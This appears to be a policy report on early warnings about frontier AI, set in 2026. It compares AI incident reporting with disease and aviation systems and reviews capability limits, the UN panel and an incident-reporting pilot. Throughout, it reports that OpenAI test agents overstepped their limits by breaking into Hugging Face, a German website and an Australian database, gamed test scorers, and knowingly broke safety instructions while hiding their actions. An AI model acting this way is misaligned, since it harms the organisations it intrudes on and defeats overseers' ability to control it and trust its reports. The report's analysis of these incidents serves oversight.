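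The White House took a mixed position. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board oversight committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. None of these promises limits the pace of development, and the accord is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. In October the administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption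 as broad, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow one.

A law could remove much of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal limit have less need to agree on one themselves. It could also impose penalties, which a voluntary pact lacks. By November Amodei was proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing at the frontier.

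Legislation would not resolve Ferguson's worry about barriers to new competitors, because large companies can afford compliance costs that might put a small one out of business. Amodei replied to similar criticism in August that the effect depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026). Legislators could test this by checking which companies a rule would burden most. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would burden Anthropic more than Cohere, but requiring expensive audits of every developer would burden Cohere more.

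### A limit based on predicting text

A limit on progress needs a measure of progress. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, here p₁ to p_N:

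log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

A lower score means better predictions, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models have since scored below 0.8, equivalent to about 2.2 tokens, and at that level they developed striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

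That uncertainty is the best argument for the measure, because a test for a particular ability can only detect what its designers thought of, whereas perplexity could show that a model is moving beyond what developers have experience with. Kumari reports that Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. But Pachocki gave neither a figure nor a date for that limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

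On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included this in a wider proposal. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. They favour basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". The company often makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI is in developer A's position in the game, except that it chose to stop.

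The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores, which come from its own code and test data. Other developers use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. An independent body could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same secret text and scoring it per character instead of per token, but only if developers gave it access to their models.

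IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the initial training on text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as programming and can greatly increase its abilities without changing its perplexity. Kaplan compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI.

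| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, because people find ways to meet a target without achieving its purpose. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the saved computing power for reinforcement learning. That could make matters worse, since badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to fool a test's automatic scorer.

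Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI wants to combine it with other evaluations. Kaplan's figures are therefore a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but a weaker one against using it alongside other measures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reaches a similar view, noting that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly moved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models improved enormously.

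Kaplan would combine capability tests after training with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring. He also wants regulators to track how much AI speeds up research, auditors to work inside companies, and developers to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Together, these measures would be harder to game than any single index of rapid progress. But each company favours measures it already uses. OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years, and Anthropic has its own capability index and embedded evaluators, so neither should choose the measure that determines which of them must stop first.

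### Who can see a race

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, used the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so outsiders who relied on that report would have underestimated it too.

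They still cannot check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could accelerate other developers. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its speed would help rivals do the same. But a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could give the same reason. Readers have to trust METR that the redacted evidence supports its conclusion.

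OpenAI instead published its perplexity scores without letting outsiders verify them. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had. A public authority with a duty of confidentiality could read what Anthropic redacted, check OpenAI's scores and compare the two without giving either company the other's methods. The comparison matters because fast progress at one company is not evidence of a race until someone knows how its rivals reacted.

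### Whom experts hold responsible

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read each other's answers and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group, and repeated rounds help clear up disagreements caused only by misunderstanding a question.

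One of the risks, "competitive dynamics", corresponds closely to unsafe competition. The experts rated its likely severity 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating. If organisations took no further measures, the experts estimated on average a 16.6 per cent chance that this risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical measures in place, five risks still had a chance above 10 per cent, but competitive dynamics was not one of them, so the experts evidently thought such measures could reduce the danger from racing.

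Across the risks, they assigned the most responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governance bodies, which include governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public most vulnerable. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of the ability to reduce a risk, the obligation to do so, and whether harm would follow from a failure to act. The findings support giving governments a part in decisions about racing, because the companies that choose the pace are not the ones most exposed to the risks.

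The percentages are beliefs, not measured frequencies, and the researchers warn that a different severity scale could move some risks above or below the 10 per cent threshold. Some panellists may also work for organisations with a stake in AI. Expert agreement does not replace the consent of the people at risk. Naming governments as responsible also does not settle whether they should act separately or together.

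### What each level lacks

Developers can recognise a race sooner than anyone else and best understand which tests a rival could safely drop. But a developer consortium cannot enforce a limit on its members and might break the law by trying to agree on one. Its members would also benefit from a limit that preserved their lead. Anthropic, as quoted in Lawfare, says a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A consortium could help specify the triggers, but its members should not judge whether one of them has met those triggers.

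A national regulator could have the power to punish, backed by an elected legislature. The United States could impose a limit on most of the leading developers at once, though it has no such law yet. The response would depend heavily on which agency received the evidence. In August, Ferguson pointed to near-weekly model releases as a sign of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A safety regulator might see the same releases as a reason to ask how long each company had tested. The government is also a competitor. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said when he announced the accord, and a president who believes that may be reluctant to slow American companies because of an uncertain warning.

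National law also leaves out developer C. The EU can regulate foreign companies only if they sell in Europe. A global body could in principle apply the same limit to every country, and would have a better claim to represent people in countries with no frontier developer. It would still need states to provide inspectors and accept its findings. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the means to halt AI development everywhere, partly by monitoring the specialised chips used for training. They concede that training might not always need so many chips. Kaplan's disclosures suggest that this is a serious problem, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's law.

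The United States and China could begin with smaller steps. The think tank IFP recommends that they use their existing talks on AI to write guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding during an emergency. But it would not let either government check whether the other's developers had slowed down, so each would still have reason to keep its own developers racing.

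## Older warning systems: disease outbreaks and aviation near misses

The International Health Regulations require almost every country to report disease outbreaks that might spread abroad. In American aviation, pilots and others report near misses, including their own mistakes, to an agency that cannot punish them. Proposals for AI often borrow from one of these two systems.

### How a disease warning travels

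The current International Health Regulations date from 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003 exposed the weaknesses of the old ones. They divide the work among local health services, national governments and the WHO. The deadlines come from the articles of the Regulations and the annexes in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

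| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice illness or deaths above the usual level and report them | Local health services | Immediately |
| Assess an urgent report | National government | 48 hours |
| Notify the WHO if the event qualifies | National contact point | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Answer a WHO question about an unofficial report | National government | 24 hours |
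| Try to agree whether the event is an international emergency | WHO director-general and the country concerned | 48 hours, after which the process continues without agreement |

To decide whether an event qualifies, national officials ask the four questions of Annex 2:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
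4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Officials must notify the WHO if they answer yes to any two of the questions. They skip the questions for smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, new subtypes of human influenza and SARS, because they must always notify the WHO of a case. Gomez and colleagues borrow this "always notify" rule for AI. For a second list of diseases, which includes Ebola and cholera, officials must always ask the questions but don't always have to notify.

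None of the questions sets a minimum number of deaths, so a state has to report an outbreak that is unexpected and likely to cross a border even if nobody has died. A similar test for AI might well have covered the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026. The agents' cooperation was unexpected, and their use of the internet could have affected other countries. But the questions leave room for judgement, and a government that fears travel bans has a reason to answer no.

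The WHO may use outbreak reports from sources other than the government, such as doctors, charities or the press, but before acting on one it must ask the country concerned to verify it. If the country refuses help and the risk is large enough, the WHO should tell other states what it knows. States should also tell the WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, about infected travellers or contaminated goods arriving from abroad. These reports make it harder for a government to hide an outbreak once it has spread to other countries.

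The WHO normally keeps a state's own notices from other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, or found that local control is likely to fail or that other countries must act at once. This probably makes governments more candid, but it can delay warnings to their neighbours.

The WHO director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the country where it occurs and a committee of experts. The country has no veto. A declaration allows the director-general to issue temporary recommendations, for example on travel, but states do not have to follow them.

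### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

The West African Ebola outbreak, which killed more than 11,000 people, began in December 2013, and Guinea and Liberia identified the virus in March 2014. PBS's *Ebola Outbreak Exposed “Organizational Failings” at WHO* recounts that Médecins Sans Frontières staff warned about the outbreak for months. The WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold.

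A panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, investigated the WHO's response to Ebola. In its interim report, the panel could not explain why warnings from May to July 2014 had not led to an adequate response (Medical Xpress, 2015). Its final report described "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring an emergency (Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, 2015). The WHO already had the warnings and the right to use them, so a wider right to use unofficial sources would not have helped in this case.

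The panel blamed states as well. CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws* reports that many had not built the surveillance that the Regulations require, and that nearly a quarter had broken the rules with travel bans and other measures that hampered the response. Such bans also discourage future reports, because they penalize a government for admitting an outbreak, even though the WHO itself cannot fine it for having one.

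Using unofficial sources worked better with COVID-19. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website and from a public disease-alert service, without a formal notification from China. It asked China for verification on 1 January 2020 and got an answer on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. The WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, 30 days after the first alert.

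The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, in *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021), concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January 2020, about a week before the WHO declared one. The panel also criticised the many governments that then waited through February to see what would happen. It wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice.

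### The amendments in force since 2025

Member states gave the WHO neither power when they amended the Regulations in 2024. The WHO must still consult a country before passing on the information it has notified, and it still needs the country's agreement to send a team. Other changes, in force since 19 September 2025, are more modest:

- A government that knows too little to answer the Annex 2 questions "should" now keep the WHO informed. Previously it "may" have done so.
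- The same change of verb applies to the WHO's sharing of information when a country declines its help.
- Annex 2 now specifically mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, a description that fits the first cases in Wuhan.
- The director-general can declare a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alert.
- A new committee of member states helps countries carry out the Regulations, but it cannot enforce them.

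Members also rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency. WHO had said in 2015, in response to the Ebola panel's report, that its members could discuss an intermediate alert. An official warning that requires less evidence than a full emergency would suit early signals about AI, but governments have declined to create one even for disease.

According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the 2024 amendments apply to 182 of 196 states. Eleven states rejected them, some only until their parliaments approve them. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, rejected them, apparently for political reasons.

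### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that this airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

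The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use the reports against those who sent them. Reynard, who directed the programme's successor, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation had misgivings about giving such sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. NASA has run the successor, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 15 April 1976, and the FAA helps pay for it.

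Reporters get three kinds of protection, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

- **Anonymity.** NASA removes names and other identifying details. It sends the part of the form that identifies the reporter back as a receipt and keeps no copy. As of 2021, NASA had never breached this confidentiality.
- **A ban on using the report.** The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to penalise someone.
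- **A waiver of penalties.** If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it may record it but will not impose a fine or suspend a licence. The violation must have been inadvertent, the person must have reported it to NASA within 10 days, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years.

NASA makes an exception for reports of crimes and accidents, which it passes to the authorities with the names still on them. Reynard thinks a reporting system could succeed without the waiver of penalties, but not without the ban on using reports as evidence.

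NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months of its aviation reporting system and issued 130 alerts about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. It now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since it began. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports, compared with one for every 11 at the start. Collecting reports is therefore only a small part of the work. Specialists have to read them, sometimes call the person who reported, and recognise when several incidents that look trivial have the same cause.

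The reports are also unusually frank. In the system's first 19 years, more than 70 per cent involved human error, which most reporters readily admitted. But the numbers do not show how often mistakes happen, because people choose whether to report them.

### A danger the regulator already knew about

Good information did not prevent an Army helicopter and an airliner from colliding near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025. The collision killed 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, examined the FAA's own flight data. Airplanes and helicopters on two nearby routes had come within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times between January 2018 and February 2025, and within 500 feet 348 times, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* by the board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026).

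In 2013, two aircraft came within 200 feet of each other at the same place, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. A working group formed after that near miss urged the FAA to move or remove the helicopter route, but the agency did not, according to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). The NTSB counted the FAA's failure to act on such recommendations as part of the collision's probable cause. It also found that the Army had taken little part in safety reporting systems, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

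The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts about six weeks after the crash. Daleo reported in November 2026 that a National Academies review had found that hazardous gaps remained (*New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*).

In American aviation, NASA collects reports, the FAA regulates and the NTSB investigates, but only the FAA could move the route. An AI warning system that only collected reports, as NASA does, would still need a regulator that had to answer serious warnings by a set date and publish its reasons if it did nothing.

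### Separating the collector from the punisher

Singapore has already drawn on the aviation example for AI. The case for having a neutral body collect reports is good when someone has made an honest mistake or noticed something odd. The OpenAI staff who saw the message board in May could have described it to such a body without first deciding whether it was serious.

But AI engineers may need protection from their employer more than from a regulator. A promise not to fine them would do little if the company could fire them for reporting a problem, so a body that collects their warnings would need to be backed by whistleblower protections such as those in California's law.

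The aviation model is also a poor fit for unsafe competition. The FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, but managers who cut weapons tests from six weeks to ten days do so deliberately. If they could escape a penalty by reporting the cut, the system would protect the conduct it was meant to expose. The body that collects reports could still accept an engineer's report about those managers, but someone with the power to punish them would have to act on it.

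### Acting on what states did not supply

The July 2026 intrusion shows how the WHO's right to use unofficial sources might work for AI. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose model was behind it. A global body with similar powers could have asked every government with a frontier developer to check whether one of its companies was responsible. With a 24-hour deadline, the answers would have been due on 17 July, three days before the two companies made the connection themselves.

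However, no American law clearly required OpenAI to search its records for the US government, so the government might have had nothing to send. The health rules partly avoid this problem by requiring each country to build its own surveillance first. For AI, a global body's right to question governments would be much less useful until those governments could get answers from developers.

The Ebola outbreak suggests that a global AI body should also have a deadline for deciding what to do with an outside warning. Without one, it may collect warnings for months, as the WHO did.

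### Where the comparison with AI fails

NASA can keep a pilot who reports a near miss anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are so few frontier AI developers that a report about 1,200 test agents sharing a message board would probably identify the company, and perhaps the team. Removing enough detail to protect the reporter might also remove what others could learn from the report.

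Because there are so few frontier AI developers, states also have less reason to agree to share warnings about AI than about disease. Any country may have the next outbreak and may need a neighbour's warning, so each has some reason to accept a duty to report. With frontier AI, the United States and China would do most of the reporting, and other countries would mostly receive warnings. Both governments also treat their models as strategic assets, so each would worry about what its reports revealed to the other.

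A disease outbreak is harder to keep secret than a problem with an AI model. Sick people go to hospitals, where doctors can notice a pattern whether or not the government wants them to. The early signs at OpenAI were mostly in internal records. Its agents also left traces elsewhere, but the full extent of these became public only months later.

Outsiders also need a developer's permission to examine a closed AI model, whereas they can test for a virus on their own. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and within days laboratories abroad had tests they could use on their own patients without China's permission. OpenAI did not let even METR's investigators run the main model behind the July attack. Outsiders can examine models with downloadable weights, but even a complete copy of a model would not show who was misusing it, because that evidence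 is in customers' private conversations.

People who misuse AI can also read the warnings, and a hacker can change methods the day a developer describes them. Warning pilots about the mountain near Dulles did not change the hazard. NASA can publish most of what it learns in a newsletter, but a body collecting AI warnings would have to share some details only with trusted recipients, and someone would have to decide which countries and companies to include.

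## The United Nations panel, the Call for Control and the Singapore reporting pilot

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly, a UN panel of scientists published its assessment of the Hugging Face intrusion. The same day, Norway and Finland launched an appeal for international control of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in that session's general debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Singapore and Britain followed with plans in October and November. None of these efforts has yet created a body with power over AI developers.

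### How the UN panel works

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Their task under the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is to analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They produce one report a year, plus shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. Their work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe options but not tell governments which to choose.

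The UN secretary-general holds an open call and recommends 40 candidates, whom the General Assembly appoints to the panel. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

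The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026 was contested. According to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, 117 states voted for the list and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and complained that the selection had not been transparent. The second complaint has some merit. Three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly then voted on the final list as a whole, so a state could not vote against one person alone.

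Once appointed, panel members can publish without anyone's approval. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, contrasts this with the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summaries and each cycle of reports takes six to seven years. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also points out two weaknesses. Thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel has to write its own rules of procedure because governments could not agree on detailed ones.

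### What the panel found about the intrusion

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief 62 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The panel published the brief unedited, in time for the leaders' meetings. The brief covers loss of control, which the panel defines as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. All three were present in the summer's Hugging Face incident.

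The panel draws two lessons. The immediate one is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, which a company can fix. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If that is correct, better network security will help only until agents understand the safeguards well enough to plan around them. The panel therefore does not accept the successful shutdown in July as evidence that people will keep control of more capable agents. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

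The panel's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, a finding that matters more for early warnings. This is a reason to pool reports across borders, though the brief does not recommend doing so. The brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments to consider.

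The panel worked from the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. Its mandate does not let it demand records, question staff or run a model, so it inherited the gaps in METR's inquiry and relied largely on OpenAI's own account of how staff had handled the early signs.

Researchers at Umeå University had already criticised this kind of dependence in the panel's preliminary report. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the report warned against developers assessing their own systems, yet relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. A panel that can only read what others publish can hardly avoid relying on such evidence, but it could state how much weight it gives to a company's account of its own failure.

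The brief is still useful to the many governments that have no AI testing institute. It gives a minister in Senegal or Chile an account of the intrusion from scientists whom OpenAI did not invite. The brief came too late to warn anyone about the July intrusion, but it may serve as an early warning about later agents.

Two days after publication, Bengio went further than the brief in a speech to the UN Security Council, asking for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Panel members are free to hold such views, but a government that already distrusts the panel may not distinguish a co-chair's advocacy from the panel's findings.

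### Members with industry jobs

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov, the member Ukraine objected to, is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. No member's profile mentions a job at OpenAI or Anthropic.

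These ties could have influenced the first brief. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, while Google and Meta compete with it. Google and Meta have also said that their own AI hacked other organisations. OpenAI's rivals would have benefited if the panel had blamed the intrusion on one company's carelessness. The panel instead put more weight on training methods that the whole industry uses, which is weak evidence that the rivals' interests did not shape the text.

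The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and keep their disclosures up to date, but does not require anyone to publish them. In July, Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of members' interests in the preliminary report. The report named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. Tucker and colleagues do not regard this as evidence of undue influence, but they want the panel to publish full declarations and to have a standing committee that can exclude members from work in which they have a conflict. Tucker's co-author Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

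The EU has stricter rules for its own scientific panel. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from Oxford, had suggested a similar approach for the UN, with a core committee of experts who had no direct ties to industry or government and up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The panel could then have drawn on companies' knowledge without including their employees among those responsible for its conclusions. Even if the membership stays the same, publishing the 40 declarations would take little effort and address much of the criticism.

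### The Call for Control

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched their appeal on the day the brief came out. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
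2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

News outlets report different numbers of signatories because some count people and others count countries. The official list of 21 September has 22 names: 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed) and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Eight of the countries belong to the EU. The others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not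 on the list. By 28 October another 11 countries had joined, including France.

The Call is not binding. It creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The first request, for "mandatory" testing, is oddly addressed to companies, since only governments can impose it. Testing before deployment would not have been enough to prevent the July intrusion, which took place during OpenAI's own tests.

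The third request is better suited to early signals. A capability threshold does not depend on harm, so states could meet before anyone was hurt. But someone would have to tell them that a model had crossed the threshold. The US government keeps its tests for such a threshold secret, and an institution with no right to see the results might learn of a dangerous model only when the developer announced it.

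The signatories have good reason to want such information. On 23 September, two days after signing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

### What the United States and China want

The United States rejects a global authority. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He argued that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. In February the American delegate had said that authoritarian states might influence an international body.

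That last worry is reasonable. Many UN members are not democracies, and a global body that received sensitive reports from developers would have to keep those reports from some of its own members. The worry applies less to the panel, which gives advice and holds no company secrets. Kratsios's advice to other countries has a practical flaw. Australia can set rules for AI products sold in Australia, but it has little control over a test in California whose agents end up in an Australian database.

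China publicly takes the opposite position. It voted for the panel's members, and its foreign ministry supports giving the UN the main role, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the Security Council debate quotes China's ambassador, Fu Cong, inviting states to join it.

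Press accounts of the Call do not explain why China stayed out. It may have done so because it prefers processes open to every UN member. Fu attacked exclusive technology "cliques" at the same debate, though dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* took this as a reference to the United States. China's support for UN oversight is also largely untested. As long as American opposition makes such oversight unlikely, China can favour it without opening its own developers to inspection.

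The United States and China pledged further talks on AI safety on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, and the Center on International Cooperation describes "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". The United States therefore objects to global authority more than to exchanging warnings. But if the two governments warn only each other, every other country has to rely on one of them to pass the warning on.

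### Singapore's reporting pilot

Støre and Stubb held an online meeting with 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October. It covered cooperation on managing risk, trust in the safety of frontier models, and common rules. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete proposal, a small, voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that he preferred this to starting with "an elaborate new international architecture".

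The participants would first agree on common categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. After learning what works, they would consider a wider system. Wong cited aviation's reporting of near misses as the model.

Most proposals for AI reporting start with developers, but Wong said in CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* that governments and businesses that use AI also run into serious failures and near misses. Such cases may fall below the thresholds of existing laws and still hold lessons for others. Starting with users is sensible for countries without a frontier developer, because they can collect reports from their own hospitals, banks and ministries without needing cooperation from OpenAI or the US government.

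Such a pilot might have helped link two incidents in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over a German website and also sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. If Germany had joined the pilot, and the website's owner and Hugging Face had both reported strange automated activity using the same categories, an analyst with both reports could have asked whether the same agents were responsible, nearly two months before the July intrusion. Wong invited "interested parties" as well as countries, so a company might be able to take part even if its government did not.

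That version is optimistic, because the owner of a small website may never hear of the pilot, and Hugging Face would first have had to notice the files. Even with both reports, the analyst could not have named OpenAI without technical traces or the company's help. The pilot would have received no report of the message board that OpenAI's staff saw inside the company in May unless OpenAI had volunteered one.

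Agreeing on categories will also be difficult. The OECD and other experts already disagree about whether a near miss counts as an incident, so two countries could file the same event differently, or one could leave it out. Governments also have reasons not to report incidents. A health ministry that reports a break-in tells other states that its database was poorly protected, and the technical traces that would help them most may reveal exactly how it was vulnerable.

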